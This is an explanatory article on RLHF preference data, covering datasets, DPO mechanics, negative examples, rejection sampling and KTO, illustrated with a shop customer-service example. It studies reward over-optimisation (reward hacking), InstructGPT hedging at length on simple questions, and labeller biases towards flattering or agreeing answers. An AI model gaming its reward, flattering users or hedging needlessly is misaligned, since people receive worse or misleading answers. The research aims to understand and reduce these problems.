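The team adds that annotators are "arguably" more consistent when they compare answers than when they write them. The paper doesn't measure this, and when three people rated the helpfulness of the same answers in a later evaluation, their agreement was only 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The result of the 180-example check also depends on the task. If the shop's staff still write clearly better replies than its model does, collecting more of their replies may help more than comparing pairs of mediocre samples.

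### What is available for free

Few organisations can commission a million comparisons, and much less data is publicly available. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data for models. Lambert also writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

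HelpSteer3, from May 2025, has about 40,000 pairs, less than 3% of Meta's total, covering general questions, science, code and several languages. Annotators scored each pair from −3 to 3, depending on which answer was better and by how much. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) dropped the ties and combined the remaining 36,000 pairs with HelpSteer2's 10,000 and others. It used the resulting 82,000 pairs to train a reward model.

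Later human datasets tend to be narrower or less controlled. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists LitBench, from July 2025, which takes its labels from social media upvotes, and a writing dataset from October 2025, labelled jointly by people and AI systems. A bigger source is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models. It had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), and in 2025 it released about 140,000 human preferences. But visitors vote by their own standards, which may have little in common with what a shop wants from its customer service.

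### Why pairs go stale

Pairs are on-policy when the answers come from the model being trained, or from a very recent version of it. Lambert uses the term a little more loosely, for data from the current family of models.

If the shop's first model is often curt, its reviewers will compare curt replies with friendly ones, and the reward model will learn to reward friendliness. After training, almost every reply is friendly, and replies now differ in whether they offer the right remedy. The old pairs contain little information about that, so the reward model becomes unreliable on the differences the shop now needs it to judge accurately.

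Meta's team warns in *Llama 2* that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" in this way. They collected comparisons in weekly batches, gathered new ones from the latest models before each round of tuning, and trained five successive RLHF versions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds, each with new preference annotations. Some of these annotations included a third, edited answer that ranked above the chosen one and can also serve as a demonstration.

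Old data can still be useful. Meta kept public preference datasets in its training mix and saw no harm from them. For the third RLHF version of Llama 2, the team trained only on answers sampled from the second version, and the model got worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed the problem.

The evidence that preference pairs must be on-policy is weaker than people usually suggest. Lambert concedes that the need "is not well documented", and in early experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, continuing to collect pairs during training helped with summaries but hardly at all with style. Style may be easier because a reward model can detect a cheerful tone in almost any text. Demonstrations don't become outdated in the same way when the model changes. If the shop switches to a new base model next year, it can reuse its file of good replies, but its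 preference pairs will show the faults of the old model.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model only approximates people's preferences, and reinforcement learning searches for answers that the reward model scores highly. Past a certain point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation without paying for a huge number of human judgements. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimised a policy against each small model and scored its answers with the large one. As optimisation continued, the large model's score rose, levelled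 off and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

They optimised in two ways: with reinforcement learning, and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Simple formulas fitted the true score in each case:

best-of-n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) For example, with made-up values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β in best-of-n, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and the whole gain has disappeared by the time d reaches 5.

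Selection is part of the explanation. If each score is the true quality plus random error, the highest-scoring answers owe their scores partly to quality and partly to luck. But Gao and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions about the errors, this would make quality improve more slowly than the scores suggest without ever making the answers worse. Something else must cause the decline. One likely cause is the reward model's unreliable scoring of unfamiliar answers, which the KL penalty is meant to guard against.

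More comparisons raised the true score and reduced the over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Training on the same pairs four times brought no improvement, while training once on four times as many pairs helped substantially. Meta's team likewise trained its reward models for only one epoch because longer training led to overfitting. An organisation with few comparisons therefore can't compensate by training on them repeatedly, whereas LIMA's researchers could do so with their 1,000 demonstrations.

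The KL penalty didn't solve the problem in these experiments. It had the same effect as stopping training early, and at any given distance from the starting policy, the true score was no higher with the penalty than without it. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings.

How much more data an organisation needs to push further is the subject of a recent follow-up. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the stand-in for people and trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

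√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. If K is the smaller term, the policy stays too close to its starting point to use everything the data could teach it. If log M is smaller, moving further away only risks over-optimisation. A sensible limit on the divergence therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Returns diminish quickly under this law. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 20,000 adds about as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. The same pattern held when the researchers used noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones, although the fit was a little worse. It also held with as few as 600 comparisons, so the threshold of 2,000 may be specific to the older models Gao and colleagues used. But neither experiment used human labels, and Aouad and colleagues picked or reweighted answers the model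 had already produced instead of running reinforcement learning.

Using DPO doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model, and the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning describes it well.

Once the true score stops rising, a team can either stop training or collect comparisons of the new model's answers and train a new reward model on them. Meta chose to collect new comparisons, and checked its reward models against a more general reward model and GPT-4. The team saw no sign of the scores diverging, and suggests that the repeated rounds of collection and training may be the reason.

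### Biases that labellers pass on

Labellers also favour qualities they weren't asked to reward. Lambert notes that people prefer longer answers, certain kinds of formatting, strong openings, and answers that flatter them or agree with what they already believe.

RLHF can turn a slight bias among reviewers into a strong one in the model. Suppose that reviewers choose the longer of two equally good replies 60% of the time. A well-fitted reward model will then score the longer reply 0.41 higher, since σ(0.41) is about 0.6. The optimal policy under the RLHF objective multiplies each reply's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If β is 0.1, a difference of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the longer reply by about 58. A model that used to write the two replies equally often would write the longer one 98% of the time.

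Instructions to contractors can also create biases. Ouyang and colleagues told theirs to reward answers that expressed uncertainty, and InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length on simple questions. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned the contractors' preference for caution.

Length and formatting biases are easier to find. The shop can count how often the chosen reply is the longer one, and add pairs in which the shorter reply is better. Correcting for length during training is less reliable. In the 2024 experiments with DPO-type methods, it didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A bias towards flattery is harder to catch, because reviewers don't notice it in themselves. Lambert relays a question from John Schulman, an InstructGPT researcher, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Someone who puts an opinion in the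 prompt may prefer the answer that agrees with it. Meta's annotators did both jobs. Separating them would make long conversations impractical, since the next message depends on which answer the labeller has just chosen.

### Buying comparisons

Organisations without their own labellers can hire a data company. Lambert describes a typical small contract, costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for six weeks. The two sides must first agree on detailed instructions for the labellers. If the work involves mathematics or code, the buyer also has to reserve labellers weeks ahead.

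The early batches are mainly for calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of them for poor quality. The new data should be visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week, but only if the buyer has a working training pipeline and reliable tests from the first day. A team doing RLHF for the first time often has neither, and it can end up paying for comparisons of answers from a model it already doubts. It can't easily pause to fix these problems, because the data company has assigned its labellers to other customers for the following weeks.

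Lambert, drawing on experience rather than a survey, also warns that data companies prioritize large or famous customers, that some have delivered what they promised only after threats of legal action, and that the standard terms often forbid the buyer from publishing the results. Even successful laboratories have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons they never used in a final model. Buying demonstrations involves much less time pressure, since they don't depend on the model's current state. For these reasons, many new teams skip human comparisons and use AI feedback or a reward model that someone else has trained.

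## What can a model learn from rejected answers that good examples do not teach?

A rejected answer shows which of the model's likely mistakes training should make less common. SFT cannot use this information because its loss covers only the demonstrated answer. The information helps most when the model often makes plausible mistakes or seldom produces the answer its developers want, and much less when the model already answers well most of the time.

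### A model with only three replies

Suppose the shop's model can give only three replies to a customer who asks how long they have to return a kettle. The good reply is friendly and gives the correct limit of 14 days. The mediocre one gives the correct limit curtly, and the bad one is friendly but says 30 days. The model currently gives these replies with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

A language model computes a score (a "logit") for each option, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. When a training step raises the log-probability of one answer, that answer's score rises in proportion to 1 − p and every other answer's score falls in proportion to p, where p is each answer's current probability. An SFT step on the good reply therefore changes the three scores in proportion to +0.8, −0.5 and −0.3.

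SFT lowers the probability of the mediocre reply, which the shop could accept, more than that of the reply that misleads customers. It lowers replies other than the gold-standard example according to how likely they already are, regardless of quality.

A DPO step on the pair good-over-bad raises the log-probability of the good reply and lowers that of the bad one. Lowering the bad reply changes the scores of the good, mediocre and bad replies by +0.2, +0.5 and −0.7. Adding this to the SFT movement gives +1, 0 and −1, so the mediocre reply's score does not change. The table shows the result of one full step in each direction, along with two other possible steps.

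| Training step | Change in scores (good, mediocre, bad) | New probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 |
| SFT on the good reply | +0.8, −0.5, −0.3 | 0.46, 0.31, 0.23 |
| DPO, good over bad | +1, 0, −1 | 0.47, 0.43, 0.10 |
| DPO, good over mediocre | +1, −1, 0 | 0.53, 0.18, 0.29 |
| Lowering the bad reply only | +0.2, +0.5, −0.7 | 0.20, 0.68, 0.12 |

In this example, SFT and DPO make the good reply more likely by about the same amount, but DPO on pairs that rank the good reply over the bad one reduces the bad one far more. If the shop's reviewers compare the good reply only with the curt one, however, the wrong deadline remains almost as common as before.

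In a real model, unlike in this example, all answers depend on the same weights, so making one answer more probable tends to make similar answers more probable too. The friendly reply with the wrong deadline shares nearly all its words with the good reply. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that fine-tuning on only the chosen answers also made the rejected answers more probable. SFT on friendly replies could therefore make the wrong deadline more common, even though no demonstration contains it.

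### The DPO loss and its scaling factor

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by rearranging the formula for the optimal RLHF policy, π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β × log Z(x)

Z(x) is the total used for rescaling. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference between two answers' rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Substituting the first term, the policy's implicit reward r̂, into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss in a shorter form:

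DPO loss = − log σ( r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected) )

To reduce the loss, training moves the weights in this direction:

β × σ( r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen) ) × [ ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) ]

The symbol ∇ means the change in weights that raises a quantity fastest. The square bracket is the +1, 0, −1 movement from the example, and the σ term in front of it is a scaling factor between 0 and 1. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the factor is 0.5. The factor rises to 0.88 if the rejected answer's implicit reward is 2 higher than the chosen answer's, and falls to 0.12 if it is 2 lower. Training therefore puts the most emphasis on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this factor the model's text could degenerate.

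With β at 0.1, the factor falls to 0.1 only after the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown about 3.5 billion times. But if both answers are 50 tokens long, each token in the chosen answer needs to become only about 25% more probable and each token in the rejected answer about 20% less, because the changes multiply across tokens.

### Rejected answers, fresh samples and reward models

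RLHF differs from SFT in more than its use of rejected answers. It also trains on the policy's own fresh samples, and it scores them with a reward model. A comparison between RLHF and SFT can't show which of these differences is responsible for a result, so researchers have compared methods that have some of them but not others:

| Method | Lowers some answers | Trains on fresh samples | Uses a reward model |
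| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on chosen answers | No | No | No |
| DPO on a fixed file of pairs | Yes | No | No |
| SFT on the best of the policy's new samples | No | Yes | Yes |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DPO on new samples, paired by a reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

PPO also lowers the probability of sampled answers that score below a typical answer, even though nobody labeled them as rejected.

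Tajwar and colleagues tested many of these methods on tasks where they controlled what counted as a good answer. In one task, the best answer was the shortest possible, which the starting model rarely produced. DPO on a fixed dataset did much better than SFT on the chosen answers, and PPO did better when its samples came from a more recent version of the policy. In another task, the best answer was 203 tokens long, the average for the dataset, and answers of that length were already common. All the methods performed about equally well on that task.

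A third task again rewarded short answers, but the researchers truncated 95% of the answers in the preference data, so the data was quite different from the starting model's usual output. DPO again beat SFT on the chosen answers, and fresh samples helped PPO even more than in the first task. In the tasks that rewarded short answers, DPO on fresh samples, which combines the two ingredients, learned faster and ended with better results than either DPO on the fixed data or PPO.

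DPO also beat SFT on the chosen answers in two tests with more ordinary data, one with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and one with a 7-billion-parameter model. A separate, larger reward model evaluated the outputs, so these results depend on its scores rather than human judgments.

Tajwar and colleagues attribute the pattern to how each method handles several good answers. SFT minimises a form of KL divergence that heavily penalises giving a low probability to any answer in the file, so the policy spreads its probability over all of them. Lowering the probability of bad answers and sampling from the policy both let the policy concentrate on a few good answers, which shifts probability faster when the starting model is far from the desired policy.

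But the SFT in these comparisons imitated the better of two existing answers, which may not have been very good. The shop's carefully written replies could contain things missing from both. The experiments show that discarding the rejected half of a preference dataset wastes information, but they do not show whether preference pairs beat gold-standard demonstrations.

### Near misses

Some rejected answers teach far more than others. Hamdan and Yuret (2025) measured this in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, using school science questions such as "Which substance is a compound?" The correct option is table salt, and the wrong ones include salt water. They trained two small sets of extra weights for the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, one on correct answers and the other on incorrect ones. For each option in a test question, they subtracted its log-probability under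 the second set from its log-probability under the first, then picked the option with the highest result.

The base model scored 60.0%. Training on all 6,615 correct answers raised this to 66.3%, and adding the copy trained on incorrect answers raised it to 81.2%. Going from 64 to 128 incorrect answers added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of correct ones added less than one point on average. Between about 64 and 256 examples, a negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as a positive one. The method worked almost as well when the base model replaced the copy trained on correct answers.

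Hamdan and Yuret then varied the wrong answers. Plausible options from the same question helped most. Answers to other science questions helped less, but even irrelevant text such as "is playing the piano" brought accuracy to about 70%. This last result suggests that part of the gain has little to do with mistakes. Subtracting a second score may correct for phrases that are likely in almost any context.

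The larger benefit of near misses is harder to attribute to other causes. SFT raised the probability of correct answers but barely lowered that of plausible wrong ones, while the copy trained on incorrect answers gave the two sharply different probabilities. Hamdan and Yuret reason that a few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model much science, so the base model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed.

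The tenfold figure applies to choosing between options. The two-copy model isn't DPO and can't easily write text, but DPO has a similar reason to benefit from near misses. If the shop pairs two replies that are identical until one says "14" and the other "30", the terms for the shared opening cancel in the loss, and training acts on the deadline. If it pairs the good reply with a rude one, training could lower the loss by changing only the tone. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) takes the idea further by training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning.

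### Training on only right or only wrong answers

Reinforcement learning with a verifier, a program that checks answers, can separate the two kinds of example more cleanly. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math, attempt 7,500 problems eight times each. They trained one version only to repeat its correct solutions and another only to avoid its incorrect ones.

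The table shows the percentage of test problems that each version answered correctly in one attempt and at least once in 256 attempts. MATH and AIME 2025 are sets of competition problems.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
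| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with correct ones weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model that never received a reward for a correct solution improved almost as much as one trained with PPO. It also kept its variety. Training only on correct solutions improved the first attempt but reduced the number of MATH problems that the model could solve at all, because every step took probability from other solutions, including valid ones. (AIME 2025 has just 30 problems, so a difference of ten points there is three problems.)

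The last row of the three-reply example shows how this can work. Lowering the probability of one answer raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. If the most likely alternative is correct, the model improves without seeing it marked as correct. In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode switched off. Training only on incorrect solutions raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scored with reasoning switched on. Training only on correct solutions did not improve its accuracy.

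The same arithmetic shows how training only on rejected answers can fail. In the example, lowering the bad reply's probability left the good one at 0.20 and raised the mediocre one to 0.68. If a model has no good alternative, this training moves it from one poor answer to another.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Mirage or Method?* that training on both correct and incorrect attempts improved performance on logic puzzles more than training on either alone. Before training, a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 1.5% of the puzzles in a set called SynLogic. Its score stayed at 1.5% after training only on incorrect attempts, rose to 24.8% with only correct ones, and reached 42.6% with both. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model started at 0.8% and scored 0.0%, 13.0% and 21.0% under the same three conditions. On mathematics, where Qwen was already strong, training on incorrect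 attempts alone worked nearly as well as standard training.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the effectiveness of training only on incorrect attempts depends on how often the model already succeeds. Their results don't fit this rule perfectly. They class Llama as weak at mathematics, yet on one set of problems it gained slightly more from incorrect attempts than from correct ones. Incorrect attempts can also be useful alongside correct ones even when they don't help alone. In the Qwen puzzle result, they achieved nothing by themselves but added almost 18 points when the model also learned from correct attempts.

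In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper without experiments, Cheng (2026) argues that developers should mainly collect judgements of what is wrong. Cheng reasons that errors are separate and checkable, while what counts as "better" depends on context, and that a model that avoids enough errors will end up giving acceptable answers. The puzzle results count against relying on this approach for tasks the model can't yet do. Cheng also accepts that helpfulness and tone, which are much of what the shop wants to teach, are hard to specify through prohibitions.

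### Why would a reward model help?

DPO already uses rejected answers, and there is a mathematical argument that adding a separate reward model can't help. The reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO, and the policy's new samples contain no human judgement until the reward model scores them. Passing the pairs through a reward model therefore can't add information about people's preferences, and may lose some.

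Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make this argument precise in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They assume that the possible reward functions are exactly the log-probabilities of the possible policies, and that training finds the exact optimum. Suppose the best-fitting reward function is r = log π*. The policy that maximises this reward plus a bonus for variety gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, which is π* itself. Fitting a policy directly to the pairs gives the same π*. A second theorem extends the result to training with a reference model, where RLHF and DPO give the same result if the network can represent the optimal policies.

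Swamy and colleagues prove a third theorem about preference training that marks each demonstration as chosen and the model's own sample as rejected. A simple version of this, with a linear loss in place of the logistic one, makes the same average update as SFT. The three-reply example shows why: if training lowers each reply as often as the model produces it, the changes to each score add up to zero. In this version, the model learns nothing on average from unjudged samples.

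The equivalence did not hold in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. One group learned by DPO on a fixed dataset of human preferences. For the other group, a reward model trained on the same dataset ranked 25 fresh samples per post, and DPO used the best and worst as a pair. Both groups used the same optimiser and settings, and all policies and reward models started from the same SFT model. GPT-4o preferred the summaries from the models trained on fresh samples. A round of training on fresh samples also improved a model already trained with DPO, without new human data.

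The researchers considered five explanations for the difference:

- Fresh samples might be valuable in themselves. But the reward model supplied all their labels, so it is unclear what they add.
- DPO on a fixed file might fail to keep the policy near the reference model. The advantage remained when both groups used the same penalty.
- Fresh samples might make optimisation easier. Nearly tripling the number of training examples by adding more prompts barely improved the results.
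- Reward models might make better use of varied data. Fresh samples still improved the DPO model when every pair in the original file came from a single model.
- Reward models might cope better with unfamiliar answers. They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which this explanation doesn't account for.

Swamy and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on the generation–verification gap. Recognising a good summary may be simpler than writing one. If so, learning a good reward model takes fewer examples than learning a good policy, even with networks of the same size. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward function, whereas DPO searches among all policies, most of which are not optimal for any such function.

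In support of this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary almost as well as one the same size as the policy. They also predicted that the advantage should disappear wherever judging was no easier than writing. To test this, they first asked for summaries of only two words, and fresh samples improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. They then rewarded overlap with a particular human-written summary. Judging a new summary then requires knowing the human one, which anyone who knows it could copy. Fresh samples brought no improvement in this test.

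These are good tests, but both results have other possible explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than longer ones, so a fixed file covers a larger share of them and fresh samples add less. In the overlap test, the reward model had no access to the human summary of a new post, so its scores were probably poor. Poor scores wouldn't help under any of the explanations.

In the experiment with pairs from a single model, fresh samples also seem to matter more than the researchers' account suggests. GPT-4o labelled the original pairs, and DPO on those pairs did about as well as DPO on new samples that came from the same starting model and were ranked by the reward model. The reward model helped only when it ranked samples from the policy that DPO had already improved. This suggests that much of its value comes from labelling answers that weren't available when people made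 their comparisons.

The length experiments by Tajwar and colleagues are also hard to explain by the difference in difficulty between recognising a good answer and producing one. The shortest possible answer is as easy to produce as to recognise, since the model only has to stop, yet DPO on fresh samples still beat DPO on a fixed dataset. The penalty for moving away from the reference model makes the true optimum less simple than always stopping immediately, so this isn't a refutation, but the difference in difficulty seems unlikely to be the whole cause.

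Swamy and colleagues say they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others, and accept that other factors may contribute. Their theory predicts that the advantage will vanish with enough human data. In their experiments it stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points whatever share of the data they used, and they take this to mean that even the full dataset was much too small. The generation–verification gap probably explains part of the advantage when answers are long and easier to judge than to write. The direct evidence comes from one task and one family of small models, so we can infer little from it about how large the effect would be for the shop.

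### What can go wrong when training lowers answers

SFT loss on a demonstrated answer reaches its minimum of zero when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. Lowering the probability of a rejected answer has no such limit, because each tenfold reduction, such as from 0.3 to 0.03, improves its log term by another 2.3. An objective that simply subtracts the log-probability of bad answers can therefore keep improving even after the model has stopped writing sensible text.

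Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) that fresh samples limit this problem. Once an answer becomes rare, the model seldom produces it, so training seldom lowers its probability further. A fixed dataset keeps presenting the same bad answer, so training keeps lowering its probability. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a fixed set of correct and incorrect solutions to school math problems, the simplest method worked well at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's responses didn't contain a final answer in the required form.

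Their remedy is to lower the probability of an incorrect solution less forcefully as it becomes less likely. If the solution is now a tenth as probable as it was when the model generated it, training lowers it with a tenth of the original force. Correct solutions keep their full weight. This method was as stable as training on the correct solutions alone, and much more accurate. The best results came when correct solutions made up about 10% to 20% of the total weight. On school mathematics, keeping one correct solution per problem and filling the rest of the dataset with incorrect ones gave 79.6% accuracy, against 75.4% with random selection. This selection helped less on harder problems early in training, when there were few correct solutions to spare.

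DPO's scaling factor also weakens the push, but it depends only on the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards, so the loss can fall while both answers become less probable. Suppose the chosen answer's log-probability drops by 5 and the rejected answer's by 18. With β at 0.1, the difference in implicit reward is 1.3, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.24. Someone watching only the loss would think training was going well, but the chosen answer is now about 150 times less probable.

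*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It can happen even when a model trains on a single prompt with one-token answers. When the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, the probability often moved to tokens that meant the opposite. Displacement isn't always harmful, since the probability may also move to other good answers, perhaps better than any in the dataset. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that displacement appears on test data as well as training data.

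The three-reply example can't produce displacement, because each reply has its own score. In a real network, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers depend on the same weights, so lowering one can also lower the other. *DPO-Shift* names similarity between the answers as an important cause and gives UltraFeedback as an example of how such pairs arise. Tajwar and colleagues also used UltraFeedback, but they describe its answers as relatively distinct because they come from models of different ability. Their 7-billion-parameter model raised the chosen answers' probability on this dataset, while a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on other data lowered the probability of both chosen and rejected answers. Model size, the amount of data and the starting point all seem to matter along with similarity.

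Near-miss pairs isolate the difference that training should act on, but they are also the most likely to cause displacement. If the shop's pairs differ only in "14" and "30", DPO could make both numbers less likely and a third deadline more likely.

A rejected answer can also contain much worth keeping. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter base model on 19,000 long reasoning examples that all ended in wrong answers. The resulting model scored 31.67 percentage points higher on a 2024 mathematics competition than the publisher's instruct version, and only 5% to 10% below a model trained on correct examples. Training that lowers the probability of every token in such an answer also makes its sound steps less likely.

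For short replies like the shop's, displacement is the more likely problem. The shop can check for it by recording the average log-probability of the chosen replies during training, separately from the loss. If that figure falls, the shop can read samples from the model to see what has replaced those replies. Adding an SFT term for the chosen replies would directly counteract the fall.

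## What can be done with ratings that do not come in pairs?

An organisation can train on ratings of single answers without turning them into pairs. The simplest way is to fine-tune on the well-rated answers and discard the rest. Newer methods, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), also use the badly rated ones, and their developers report results about as good as DPO's or better. The quality of the ratings is usually a bigger problem than the lack of pairs, because people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down aren't typical users and are sometimes rating something other than the answer.

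Contextual AI, the company that helped develop KTO, argues that every business already has this kind of feedback, since it can label each customer conversation by whether it led to a sale. These labels are very noisy, because a customer may get an excellent answer and then find the product cheaper elsewhere.

### Two thousand ratings and forty pairs

Suppose the shop puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its model's replies and collects 2,000 ratings, 600 up and 1,400 down. Customers rarely type the same message twice, so only 40 prompts have one approved and one rejected reply. SFT can use the 600 approved replies. DPO can use the 40 pairs, or 80 replies, while a method for unpaired ratings can use all 2,000.

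Edits are more useful than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. If an employee corrects the model's draft before sending it, the shop only has to save both versions to get a demonstration (the corrected version) and a preference pair (the corrected version over the draft).

### FeedME, the method that people mistook for RLHF

For most of 2022, OpenAI sold models trained on highly rated samples, while many outsiders believed that the models had been trained with RLHF. The mistake was easy to make because the InstructGPT paper describes RLHF, as does *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's January announcement that InstructGPT models were now the default for its paying developers. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI said that the deployed models used the same human feedback data but a "similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe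 later.

OpenAI described a method called FeedME, short for "feedback made easy", in an index of models it published for researchers. FeedME was SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. The index listed text-davinci-002 under FeedME and text-davinci-003, released in November 2022, under PPO with a reward model, which is classical RLHF.

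By then, people had noticed that text-davinci-002 tended to give nearly the same answer again and again, and had attributed this to RLHF. The index showed that a model could have this tendency without being trained with RLHF itself. RLHF could still have contributed indirectly, because the top-rated samples came from a mix of existing OpenAI models. If some of those had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned the tendency from their samples during SFT.

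Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares the two models, which look like a natural experiment. Scale supplied human feedback to OpenAI, so it had an interest in the result. With no examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 was more than 30% more accurate than the older model at classifying 250 restaurant and shop reviews. With four examples, it was slightly less accurate, at 87.2% against 91.6%. It was much better at rhyming. Its summaries of the same articles were about 65% longer, and when asked for a single sentence it averaged 42 words, against 23 for the older model.

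These results could help a customer choose between the models, but they can't isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI generally trained each model on the best data it had at the time, so the two probably learned from different data, and text-davinci-003 may have gone through FeedME before PPO. One would expect longer answers from a model trained against a reward model that learned from people who prefer them, but the comparison can't confirm that cause either. A fair test would start from the same model and use the same prompts and labellers. The episode does show that SFT on carefully filtered samples was good enough for a commercial product.

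### Rejection sampling

FeedME depended on people to rate the samples. Rejection sampling gives that job to a reward model, so a team can filter far more answers than people could read. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, describes the steps:

1. Choose the prompts, and have the current model generate perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each.
2. Score every answer with the reward model.
3. Keep the best answers.
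4. Fine-tune the model on them with the ordinary SFT loss.

A team that stops after the third step and sends the best answer to the user is doing best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged.

"Best" can mean the best answer to each prompt or the best answers in the whole batch. In Lambert's example, the top answers to five prompts score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and keeping one answer per prompt selects these five. Keeping the five highest scores overall replaces the 0.6 answer with a second answer to the third prompt that scored 0.7, which leaves the fifth prompt out of the training file. Selecting across the batch therefore favors easy prompts over hard ones. Scores from a reward model trained on comparisons also aren't comparable between prompts, so keeping one answer per prompt is safer.

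Rejection sampling blurs the line between SFT and RLHF. The loss is the SFT loss, but the answers come from the model itself and human preferences decide which ones it imitates. The overlap is partly mathematical. Suppose each kept answer earns a reward of 1 and each discarded answer 0. The simplest reinforcement learning update is

average of reward × ∇ log π(y | x)

over the model's own samples. The discarded answers contribute nothing, and what remains is the SFT update on the kept ones, up to a constant. This holds exactly only while the samples are fresh. A team that generates new answers after every few updates is close to doing reinforcement learning, while one that generates a single file and trains on it for several epochs is closer to ordinary SFT.

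In one round, training on the best of n answers can make any answer at most n times as probable as before, so 20 samples per prompt won't make a one-in-a-million answer common. The model also learns nothing from the discarded answers.

The shop has no reward model, but it could train one on its 2,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Lambert describes "outcome reward models", which learn from single answers labelled correct or incorrect and return a probability. A similar classifier would predict how likely a reply is to get a thumbs up. If customers with missing parcels are usually angry, it would probably give low scores to every reply about missing parcels, which is another reason to compare replies only with others to the same prompt.

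### KTO

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for learning from good and bad answers without pairing them. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and usually feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

KTO uses the same implicit reward r̂ as DPO, which is positive if training has made an answer more probable and negative if it has made it less so. DPO compares the rewards of two answers to one prompt. KTO compares a single answer's reward with a reference point z, which is β times an estimate of how far the whole policy has moved from the reference model:

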